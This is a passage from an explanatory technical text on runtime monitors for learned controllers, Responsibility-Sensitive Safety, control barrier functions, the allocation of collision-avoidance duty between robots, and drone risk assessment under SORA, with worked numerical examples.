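The learned controller must have no route to the motors except through the monitor. A forgotten maintenance port would break this rule, and so would the more tempting shortcut of skipping the monitor's check when the network reports high confidence. That shortcut would make the check depend on the network's own output, and a badly trained network can report high confidence when it is wrong. The monitor can, however, safely use the network's suggestions to make the approved set smaller.

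Errors also accumulate over a journey. Wan and colleagues bound the chance of at least one safety violation by adding three kinds of risk:

**P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η**

Γ is the chance that the true state ever lies outside the range the monitor has estimated from its sensors. εₜ is the chance that the monitor approves an action at step *t* that is not safe for every state in that range. η is the remaining risk from the design itself, such as a fallback that does not work as its designers predicted.

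In an invented example, a drone flies for 20 minutes with ten checks a second, or 12,000 in total. If Γ is 0.1%, η is 0.01% and each εₜ is one in a million, the bound is 1.31%, nearly all of it from the repeated checks. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend an approval calculation with no random element, which designers can prove correct once. Every εₜ is then zero, and the bound falls to 0.11%.

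The bound stays the same if someone replaces the planner, even in mid-flight, but only if its terms hold for every possible planner. Suppose a parachute fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the old planner needed it once in 200 flights, the aircraft would crash once in 200,000 flights. If a new planner needs it once in ten flights, the rate rises to one in 10,000. A safety case that assumed the parachute would rarely be needed would then be invalid, even though the monitor and parachute had not changed.

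The sensor estimates can depend on the old planner too. If engineers measured the camera's errors while the drone flew slowly, the measurements may not apply to a new planner that takes corners fast enough to blur the image. Wan and colleagues warn that calibrating the estimates on one controller's journeys does not make them valid for others. The mathematical case for easy replacement therefore holds, but a company can rely on it in practice only after testing its sensors and fallback under harder use than its present controller requires. The theory also covers only a single monitor on a single route to the motors.

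### The limit set by poor sensing

No monitor can separate situations that look the same to its sensors. A pavement robot arrives at a shop doorway that is either open or closed by a clean glass door, which its lidar may fail to detect. Driving forward is safe in one case and not in the other. Wan and colleagues show that:

**α + β + δ ≥ 1**

α is the monitor's chance of approving an unsafe action when the door is closed, and β is its chance of refusing the useful action when the door is open. δ measures how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the readings are identical and the company accepts a 1% chance of wrongly approving the action, the monitor must refuse the useful action at least 99% of the time when the door is open. If a better sensor raises δ to 0.6, this minimum falls to 39%.

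Better software cannot avoid this trade-off, but designers can, by keeping the robot away from shops with glass doors or having it move forward so slowly that touching the glass does no damage. If neither is possible, the robot has to use its fallback and wait outside.

### External and internal controls

At a doorway, the monitor can at least check something physical, but in other uses of AI the harmful output may look ordinary. Controls can be external, acting on what the AI system does, or internal, acting on the model itself, for instance through its training. Safety researchers at the University of York have ranked controls for AI, from conventional engineered checks on visible behaviour to hybrid measures, which combine different kinds of control. Starting with the conventional checks makes sense because engineers can verify them without understanding the model, and they still work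 after somebody retrains it.

The York researchers' example of a drone's stall limit suits an external check. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Engineers know roughly where the limit is, sensors can measure how close the aircraft is to it, and a simple monitor can reject a command that would cross it, regardless of why the network produced that command.

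They contrast this with an AI system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A conventional check can block a dose dangerous for anybody, but a dose within the normal range may still be wrong for a particular patient, and the harm may occur before anyone detects it. The switching condition is hard to meet here because nobody can take back a dose, and withholding treatment can also kill the patient. Developers therefore also need internal controls, such as training that penalises sudden changes in dose, and a clinician has to judge each recommendation.

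*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These models would interpret scenes and suggest plans but not control the machine directly. They would have to express their output in an explicit form, such as a list of objects with positions and uncertainties, so that conventional software could check it. A Simplex monitor and fallback would supervise the result. This allows external checks on more of the system's behaviour, although an error in the list can still make a check give the wrong result.

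### Using one model to guard another

When no simple rule captures the hazard, a second learned model can serve as the monitor, but two models of the same kind may fail on the same inputs, especially if they learned from similar data. Suppose a driving model and its monitor each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If the monitor instead misses half of the people that the driving model misses, this happens once in 200 encounters, or fifty times as often.

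Nuclear engineers have long had the same concern about ordinary software, that a fault in one copy will be in every identical copy. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering work with teams of AI agents, cites operating experience from digital control systems in which this was the main common-cause concern. The established defence is design diversity, which means building each system differently. The proposal therefore uses a rules engine to choose between the learned agents and validated conventional algorithms.

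Another problem is that, under F3269, a learned guard would need the same assurance as the function it supervises, which needs a guard because it lacks that assurance. A second model can still catch errors that nothing else would, and a hospital might reasonably want one to flag unusual doses. But its developers should measure how often both models fail together before claiming that it reduces risk, and a safety case should not count it as the verified monitor.

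### Two experiments from 2026

The opposite arrangement, in which a conventional monitor uses information from the model it supervises, is also controversial. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, tried this in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) to stop a simulated driverless car from braking unnecessarily. Their earlier design paired a learned driving model with a conventional lidar detector. The detector is certain to find any obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *x* is its distance and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and software. Engineers can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car also brakes for objects beside its path.

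The new design gives the safety software the learned model's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. To test it, Bansal and colleagues made the learned model miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

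| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| New design | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Under both protected designs, the car stopped safely for an obstacle in its lane but never finished the route. In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues sent the obstacle's position back to the planner and let it propose a new path before the fallback took over. The car then completed 29 of 39 routes. Retrying this way adds no risk if the monitor never passes an unsafe plan, as the design assumes. If the monitor passed 5% of unsafe plans, one retry could raise the risk of an unsafe plan getting through to almost 10%.

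Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26%. The safety claim rests mainly on a proof. The proof assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The proof also treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither feeds into the other. Safety engineers normally need a stronger kind of independence than this. Both functions use the same cameras and lidar, so low sun could affect them together. Bansal and colleagues accept that their new design is riskier than the old one when both functions fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time when nothing protects against it, and the lane error misleads the safety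 software half the time. When both faults occur, their formulas give an accident rate of 20% for the old design, 56% for the new one and 92% for the learned model alone. The new design is a reasonable trade only if double failures are very rare, and the experiment did not measure how often they happen.

Like the welding cell's controller, a monitor doesn't protect against hazards its designers left out. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of fuel. They tested each type of monitor in 108 drives. A Simplex monitor that checked only for dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish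 its mission raised this to 73% and reduced violations of restricted areas from 0.31 to 0.15 per drive.

The same experiment supports looking ahead before switching. A monitor that checked the mission rules only against the car's current state detected some faults and used the fallback about 30 times per drive, compared with about five for the predictive monitor. The car still completed only 44% of its missions, because the monitor often acted too late for the car to recover. Most of these tests used a planner with fixed rules, so they are better evidence of what a monitor should check than of how learned controllers fail.

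### Who answers for each part

F3269 places its general duties on the "designer", the person or organisation responsible for designing, developing or integrating the whole system. The designer must set the limits, calculate the coverage, account for delays and make sure the system detects failures in its own components. No mandatory requirement applies to the maker of the learned controller. This is deliberate, because the standard allows designers to use products whose source code they cannot obtain, from suppliers who may not know that their product is flying an aircraft.

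The designer must therefore answer for both choosing the learned part and containing it. But once the machine is in service, other people control many of the conditions the safety argument depends on. A sensible division of role responsibility would be as follows.

| Part | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and switch | Designer proves the switching condition and sets the limits | Designer repeats the analysis if the sensors, weight or computer change |
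| Fallback | Designer shows that it works throughout the coverage | Operator maintains the brakes, parachute or other equipment it needs |
| Learned controller | Developer tests it and discloses known weaknesses; designer decides whether to use it | Developer announces every update; designer checks that the safety argument still applies |
| Sensors | Designer measures their errors under demanding conditions | Operator cleans and calibrates them, and keeps the machine within its coverage |

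The operator should also record each time the fallback takes over and send the figures to the designer and the developer. If activations rise from one in 200 flights to one in ten after an update, the monitor may be working perfectly, but someone needs the authority to withdraw the new controller before the parachute fails.

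## Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

A runtime monitor checks one machine against limits its designer set. But no machine alone controls its distance from another moving object. If two delivery robots meet in a narrow passage, they can stay apart if either one stops or both slow down. The safety constraint applies to the robots jointly, so somebody has to decide how much each must contribute.

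One approach is to write rules of the road that assign each party its duty in advance. Another is to express the joint constraint as a mathematical condition and divide it among the parties.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel company that makes driving systems. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

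Under RSS, a car should never cause a crash and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It may still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by vehicles in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prove mathematically that a car meets this standard, because they estimated that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours by testing would take about thirty billion miles of driving.

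The model turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The last rule can override traffic law. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in a car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane if that lane is clear, even if this means crossing a line it normally may not cross.

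The rules must also be permissive enough for the car to drive in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a version that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed, because such a car would block traffic.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule requires a car to stay far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. RSS calculates this distance from a pessimistic but limited set of assumptions. Let *v_r* and *v_f* be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* the rear car's response time.

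1. During the response time, the rear car may still be accelerating, at up to *a*. It travels *v_r*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v_r* + *a*ρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b_min*, and needs up to (*v_r* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b_min* to stop.
3. The front car brakes at no more than *b_max*, so it travels at least *v_f*² ÷ 2*b_max* before it stops.
4. The rear car must start far enough back to cover the difference.

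Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The minimum distance is:

***d* = *v_r*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v_r* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b_min* − *v_f*² ÷ 2*b_max***

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

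| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at its original speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.00 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Rear car's braking from 21 m/s | 21² ÷ (2 × 4) | 55.13 |
| Front car's braking from 20 m/s | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.00 |
| Minimum distance | | 40.38 |

At this speed, 40.4 metres is almost exactly the two-second gap that learner drivers are taught to leave. Most of this distance comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. If both braked at 8 m/s², 12.8 metres would be enough. If worn brakes reduced the rear car's deceleration from 4 to 3.5 m/s², it would need 48.3 metres.

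When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that, if the assumptions hold, this response prevents the rear car from ever hitting the front one. Every unsafe period starts from a safe gap and ends without a crash, so the same argument applies to the next one.

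*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for movement along a lane. The proof also applies to the code generated from the model, so engineers can run the same rules in a simulator.

### How the rules assign fault

After a crash, an investigator using RSS finds the moment when the distance became unsafe and checks what each car did next. A car that failed to make its proper response is responsible. If the front car in the example braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car took 1.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, the rear car is at fault. The front car would be at fault if it rolled backwards down a hill into the car behind.

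Two cars approaching each other in one lane both have to brake, so their stopping distances add up. The car on the wrong side has to brake harder. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, with the response time and acceleration above, the minimum distance between them is about 149 metres when the car on the wrong side must brake at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s².

By design, RSS gives the front car no duty to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. A car between a braking lorry and a tailgater would otherwise have to accelerate and brake at once. Without that duty, the car can calculate a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest.

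*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. The boundary between the two depends on what a particular society accepts, and no formula can determine where it should be. For example, a merge that seems normal in Naples might seem reckless in Oslo.

### Choosing the assumptions

The proof holds only if real cars stay within its assumed parameters. If better tyres let the front car in the example brake at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 6.3 m/s despite following every rule. The rear car's designers could protect against this by assuming harder braking, but the car would then leave larger gaps. If they assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the minimum distance would rise to 65.4 metres, and traffic could not flow normally.

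Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and automated drivers. This is reasonable, because the values determine how much risk the public bears. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites work that calibrated the model on records of ordinary driving. A regulator can use such records to find out how often drivers brake at 10 m/s², but still has to decide how rare an event must be before the cars may ignore it.

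The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It specifies the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a set of driving scenarios, based on what is "reasonably foreseeable". IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) uses the example of a pedestrian who could jump sideways into the road at any moment. A car that always allowed for this would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. A companion document, IEEE 3321, helps developers find suitable values for the assumptions. An amendment adds more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the amendment's approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer.

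RSS also depends on accurate perception, because it calculates the gap from sensor measurements. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18, the rear car will follow 4.8 metres too closely, and it will leave no gap for a cyclist it has not detected. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, the IEEE 2846 standard excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

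Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' answer is redundancy, with at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. They argue that engineers can test each system on recorded data. As with other layers of protection, redundancy helps only if the two systems do not fail together. The 2022 introduction also cites PURSS, an extension of RSS meant to account for uncertain perception.

### Control barrier functions

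RSS needs a separate rule for each type of encounter. Control barrier functions, which Altunkaya and Özkol used to keep an aircraft above the ground, are more general. Engineers choose a function *h* that measures how safe the current state *x* is. The safe set contains every state in which *h*(*x*) is zero or more. To keep the system in that set, its actions must satisfy:

**d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)**

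Here α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the limit, only slowly close to it, and not at all once it is reached. A system that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore never leaves the set. Engineers often build the condition into a safety filter, which changes the main controller's command only as much as needed to meet the condition.

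Suppose two warehouse robots are driving towards each other along an aisle. Let *d* be the distance between them beyond a required minimum gap, *v* their closing speed, and *a* their combined braking. Their designers want them always to be able to stop with 6 m/s² of combined braking, which takes *v*²/12 metres. A suitable function is:

***h* = *d* − *v*²/12**

The distance *d* falls at rate *v*, and *v* falls at rate *a*, so d*h*/d*t* is *v*(*a*/6 − 1). If the designers choose α(*h*) = *h* and the robots are closing at 6 m/s, the condition requires the following.

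| Distance beyond the minimum gap | *h* | Combined braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 6 | None |
| 6 m | 3 | At least 3 m/s² |
| 3 m | 0 | At least 6 m/s² |

### Splitting the condition

At 3 metres, the robots together need 6 m/s² of braking. Each can supply at most 4 m/s², so they have 8 m/s² between them. A responsibility allocation sets how much of the 6 m/s² each robot must supply.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, start from an even split and add an adjustment γ for each agent. A positive γ means more responsibility and a negative one means less. For the two robots at 3 metres, the conditions become:

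***a*₁ ≥ 3 + γ₁ and *a*₂ ≥ 3 + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ ≥ 0**

If each robot meets its own condition, adding the two conditions together shows that the robots also meet the joint one. The adjustments can change with the situation, as long as their sum is never negative.

| Split | Robot A must supply | Robot B must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | Works |
| 80/20 | 4.8 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | Infeasible, because A can supply only 4 |
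| Each expects the other to do 60% | 2.4 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | Total of 4.8, so the joint condition fails |

The 80/20 split fails even though the robots have enough combined braking capacity. B could brake 2.8 m/s² harder but has no instruction to do so. Any split that gives A between a third and two-thirds of the braking would succeed.

In the last row, each robot does everything its own software requires, so neither would record a fault. The adjustments are −0.6 each, which breaks the rule that their sum must not be negative. With 4.8 m/s² of combined braking, the robots need 3.75 metres to stop but have only 3, so they are still closing at 2.7 m/s when they reach the minimum gap. One company can prevent this by installing the same allocation in all its robots. On a public road, a car cannot inspect the allocation used by another maker's software or by a human driver.

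A cautious designer could program each robot to assume the other will not help avoid a collision. Each would then have to start braking earlier, because at 3 metres neither can supply the necessary 6 m/s² alone. Cosner and colleagues criticise worst-case methods, among which they include RSS, for making cars too cautious to drive normally. RSS limits its worst case to behaviour that its parameters define as reasonable, but a car programmed to allow for the vehicle ahead braking at 8 m/s² still leaves a gap that other drivers may cut into.

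### Learning the split from human drivers

Cosner and colleagues tried to find out how much help drivers expect from each other. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic in Boston's Seaport district. The network used a picture of the scene and the cars' relative positions and speeds to estimate a division of responsibility that would make the recorded driving acceptable. It generally gave more responsibility to a following car than to the car in front, and made a car waiting at a junction responsible for staying out of the way of one already crossing.

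They then tested the learned allocation as a safety filter in 120 ten-second simulated scenarios. To give the filter something to correct, they made the car's controller accelerate by an extra 1 m/s².

| Measure | Worst-case assumption | Even split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that broke the constraint | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
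| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Score for distance covered | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned split was as safe as the worst-case assumption, and the car travelled almost as far as it did with an even split. However, the learned split led to violations in one of 120 scenarios and the even split in three, a difference too small to show that learning made the car safer. The problem with the worst-case assumption is clearer, because it rejects 44% of ordinary human driving and would be hard to use in traffic. The model also treated every road user as a vehicle, and its training data left out encounters between cars travelling in nearly opposite directions.

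The recordings can't show why a driver slowed down. The driver may have been making room for another car or looking for a parking space. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, therefore measured responsibility as how far an agent departs from what it wanted to do. Their model, in simplified form, chooses the two agents' actions *u*₁ and *u*₂ to minimise:

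**γ₁(*u*₁ − desired *u*₁)² + γ₂(*u*₂ − desired *u*₂)²**

The actions must also satisfy the joint safety condition. In this version, a larger γ penalizes departures from the plan more heavily, so it means *less* responsibility. If both robots in the aisle planned to keep their speed, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would make the first supply 2.4 m/s² and the second 3.6 m/s².

Remy and colleagues applied this to pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When a faster car came from behind, the slower driver tended to give way, and the model learned that pattern. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other. The model averaged these outcomes into an even split that matched neither. The results also depend on a hand-written guess about what each driver wanted.

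In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (April 2026), Remy, Chang and Leung addressed the averaging problem with a model that gives a range of possible allocations and their probabilities. They trained and tested it on about 30,000 data points from five minutes of drone recordings of one busy junction. At one moment, for example, the model treated it as possible that an approaching car would either speed up or slow down. When that car reached the junction after another car, the model assigned it more of the duty to give way.

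Nobody can check these allocations directly, because no dataset records drivers' true shares of responsibility. Remy and colleagues instead used them to predict the cars' positions over the next second. The average error was 18 to 22 centimetres, depending on the version, compared with 41 centimetres when they predicted that each driver would do what they were assumed to want. A similar network that predicted the cars' actions without calculating responsibility had an error of only 14 centimetres, so the reason to use the responsibility model is that engineers can interpret it. However, most cars at the junction were moving at a steady speed, and two of the five versions learned to give every car the same share in every situation.

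### Auctioning the duty

Machines that can communicate do not need to guess how much of the duty each will take on. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, October 2025) describes an auction, tested in simulation, that assigns the duty between vehicles. Each vehicle in a pair calculates how much it would have to change its planned acceleration to keep the two apart. The one with the smaller change takes on the whole constraint, and the other can ignore it.

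In every pair of vehicles that might collide, at least one must be responsible for avoiding the collision. A vehicle enters an infinite bid if avoiding the collision alone would exceed its acceleration limit. If both vehicles enter infinite bids, both must act. This would happen to the two robots 3 metres apart if each assumed that the other would keep its speed, because neither could supply the required 6 m/s² alone.

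Autenrieb and Spiller report safe separation in simulations with three, eight and twenty vehicles, but do not compare their method with others. Their March 2026 follow-up with colleagues, *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, replaces the auction with a central program that assigns responsibility for every pair of vehicles at once. In one simulation, all 100 vehicles reached their destinations in 7.5 seconds, compared with 22.6 seconds when every vehicle avoided every neighbour. Most of the delay came from vehicles reacting to conflicts that their neighbours were already resolving.

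That test left out the vehicles' acceleration limits. The safety proof applies only if each vehicle can carry out whatever it is assigned, and the 80/20 split violates that condition. An auction also depends on honest bids. If two companies shared a warehouse, one could program its robots to exaggerate the burden of giving way, and the other company's robots would do most of the braking.

### Testing whether a split is feasible

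Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, published a way to check this in September 2026. Their test compares the demand that the safety constraints create with the supply available from the robots' motors and brakes. For the two robots in the aisle, demand is 6 m/s² and supply is 8, so a safe joint action exists. The test then calculates each robot's own margin. If a robot can supply 4 m/s² and has a share θ of the work:

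**margin = 4 − 6θ**

An even split gives both robots a margin of 1. The 80/20 split gives one robot a margin of −0.8, which means it has no acceptable action, and the other a margin of 2.8. Sah and Keshavan choose the split that makes the smaller margin as large as possible. If B's brakes had worn until they supplied only 2 m/s², that split would give A two-thirds of the braking and leave both robots with a margin of zero.

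With more robots, the calculation has to cover all pairs at once, because braking to avoid one neighbour may bring a robot closer to another. Sah and Keshavan simulated groups of 6 to 12 robots crossing a small area. The table gives results for 160 tasks with robots of unequal power.

| How the robots split each constraint | Steps at which a robot had no acceptable action | Runs that broke the safety distance |
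|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| In proportion to their power | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| By the feasibility calculation | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Giving stronger robots more of the avoidance work barely helped, since a strong robot may already be busy avoiding another robot. The calculated split came close to matching a central controller, which had no acceptable action at 5.6% of steps. Even so, robots broke the safety distance in 15% of runs. When no split works, the program chooses the actions that keep the worst margin as high as possible, which reduces the danger but does not guarantee safety.

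The test could also help designers decide which routes to separate. Retuning the safety condition can change the demand, but it normally can't increase the supply. In 52 conflicts, the method identified a pair of robots whose constraint was causing the problem, and relaxing that constraint made a solution possible in 94% of them. The method has not been tried on real robots. It needs a computer that knows the state of every robot and can send each one its share, which is possible in a warehouse but not among unrelated road users on a street.

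### Is a computed share responsibility?

A robot's share of the braking is at most a task given to its controller. This resembles role responsibility, except that a robot cannot be held accountable for failing to do the task. Accountability lies with the people who chose how to divide the braking, set the assumptions and maintained the brakes.

| Decision or duty | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
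| How hard other road users may brake, and how the parties divide the duty | Regulator or standards body on public roads; site operator in a warehouse |
| Response time, sensing and correct use of the rules | Developer |
| Braking that still matches the assumed rate | Operator |
| What the machine does when no split is feasible | Developer, with the operator's agreement |

Legal responsibility depends on more than a formula can measure. Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) reported that RSS could bring certainty to liability and blame. RSS can help by providing a clear standard and a record of who met it. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves call it one interpretation of the duty of care, whose meaning changes with social norms and court decisions. A court could accept that a car made the proper response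 and still find the manufacturer liable for a defective sensor.

The learned allocations are further from the law. Cosner and colleagues used their learned allocation to analyse two crashes. In the first, a car ran into another from behind, and they found the following car responsible, which matches common sense. In the second, a car turned onto a road in front of another, which kept accelerating. They found the turning car irresponsible at first but the accelerating car ultimately to blame, because it broke its constraint by more just before the impact. A court might put more weight on who had right of way, and would want to know what each driver could see. Cosner and colleagues accept that their reading is subjective and one of many.

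Someone who does less than their share to avoid a collision is not necessarily morally to blame either. Few people would blame a driver who braked too gently because of a heart attack.

### Copying unfair habits

A model trained on human behaviour learns what people do, including things they should not do. Remy and colleagues' lane-swapping data contained many cases of faster cars overtaking slower ones, and they acknowledge that their model reproduced this bias. A car that used the model would tend to give way to faster drivers and act as if slower drivers will give way to it. If drivers in the training data often passed cyclists too closely, a model could similarly assign cyclists the responsibility for keeping clear.

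Remy and colleagues built in one form of fairness. If two cars swap situations, their shares swap too, so a car's label in the data cannot affect its share. But the preference for speed remains, because speed is part of the situation rather than the label.

An unfair split of the duty is safe only if the shares add up and everyone can and does do their share. An elderly pedestrian may be unable to jump clear, even if younger people in the recordings often did. Predictability is a better argument for learning the split from people than the claim that the shares add up, because a car that ignores local habits may surprise the drivers around it.

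Designers can use the learned model to predict what others will do without letting it decide how much of the duty to avoid a collision falls on them. They can set the machine's minimum share by hand, and raise it to the whole duty when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. The standard separation distance for robot arms already assumes that the robot does all the stopping.

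## Drone approvals that assign each safeguard to an organisation

People have to maintain a robot's brakes even when its controller does some of the braking. European drone regulators settle who does this kind of work before a flight takes place, using a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, wrote the method, and Australia's regulator, CASA, also uses it (*Specific operations risk assessment*).

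JARUS published the current version, 2.5, in May 2024 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted it in September 2025 in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), and EASA's consolidated rules of June 2026 include it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft*. Some approvals still use version 2.0. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) allowed operators to apply under that version until 31 March 2026 for approvals that last two years.

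EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the European text. It covers flights in the "specific" category, which need approval but not the full certification required for operations such as carrying passengers. The aim is that people not involved in a drone flight face no more risk from it than from crewed aircraft. EASA sets this at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Collisions with crewed aircraft must stay below one per ten million flight hours where pilots mainly look out for each other, and below one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

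### Ground risk

In an invented example, a company wants to inspect roofs and phone masts across a suburb. Its drone is 0.9 metres across, weighs 6 kilograms and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. It will fly out of its pilot's sight and no higher than 60 metres.

The company first describes the operation and maps where the drone will fly. It then surrounds the planned route with a contingency volume, in which the crew can still bring a straying drone back or land it safely. It surrounds that volume with a ground risk buffer, where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. A simple starting rule is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground.

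The drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density inside this boundary then give a ground risk class. These are the classes for smaller drones:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bystanders allowed in | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
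| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The densest part of the suburb has 1,500 people per square kilometre, so the flight starts in class 5. The company can lower the class by earning points for mitigations, and each point represents a roughly tenfold cut in risk. It can fly when fewer people are about, watch the ground and steer round anyone below, or soften the impact of a crash. It can also count the shelter that buildings provide, since EASA cites research that people spend at most 10% of their time outdoors. For a drone under 25 kilograms, the operator only has to declare that most people below will be under cover and that the drone will not fly over large outdoor crowds. This earns one point, which lowers the flight to class 4. A flight that remains above class 7 needs full certification.

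### Air risk and the assurance level

An air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. The ground and air classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL.

| Air class | Ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (fewest encounters) | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
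| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d (most encounters) | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Suppose the airspace over the suburb is in air class c. The flight is then at SAIL IV with or without the credit for roofs, so the company has to reduce the air risk too. It posts observers along the route to scan the sky and radio the pilot, close enough together that one of them could always see the drone. This lowers the air class to b and the flight to SAIL III. EASA also accepts the observers as the means of avoiding other aircraft. Without them, the drone would need a system to detect and avoid traffic.

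EASA assumes that observers cannot see traffic more than about 3.7 kilometres away, and says their messages should reach the pilot in under 15 seconds. A helicopter approaching at 60 metres per second covers that distance in about 62 seconds, which could leave the pilot only about 47 seconds to get the drone out of the way.

Each higher SAIL requires the operator to lose control less often. EASA's figures imply a limit of about one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III and one per 10,000 at SAIL IV. A rough calculation shows why credit for roofs justifies the difference:

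**deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × exposed people per m² × area hit**

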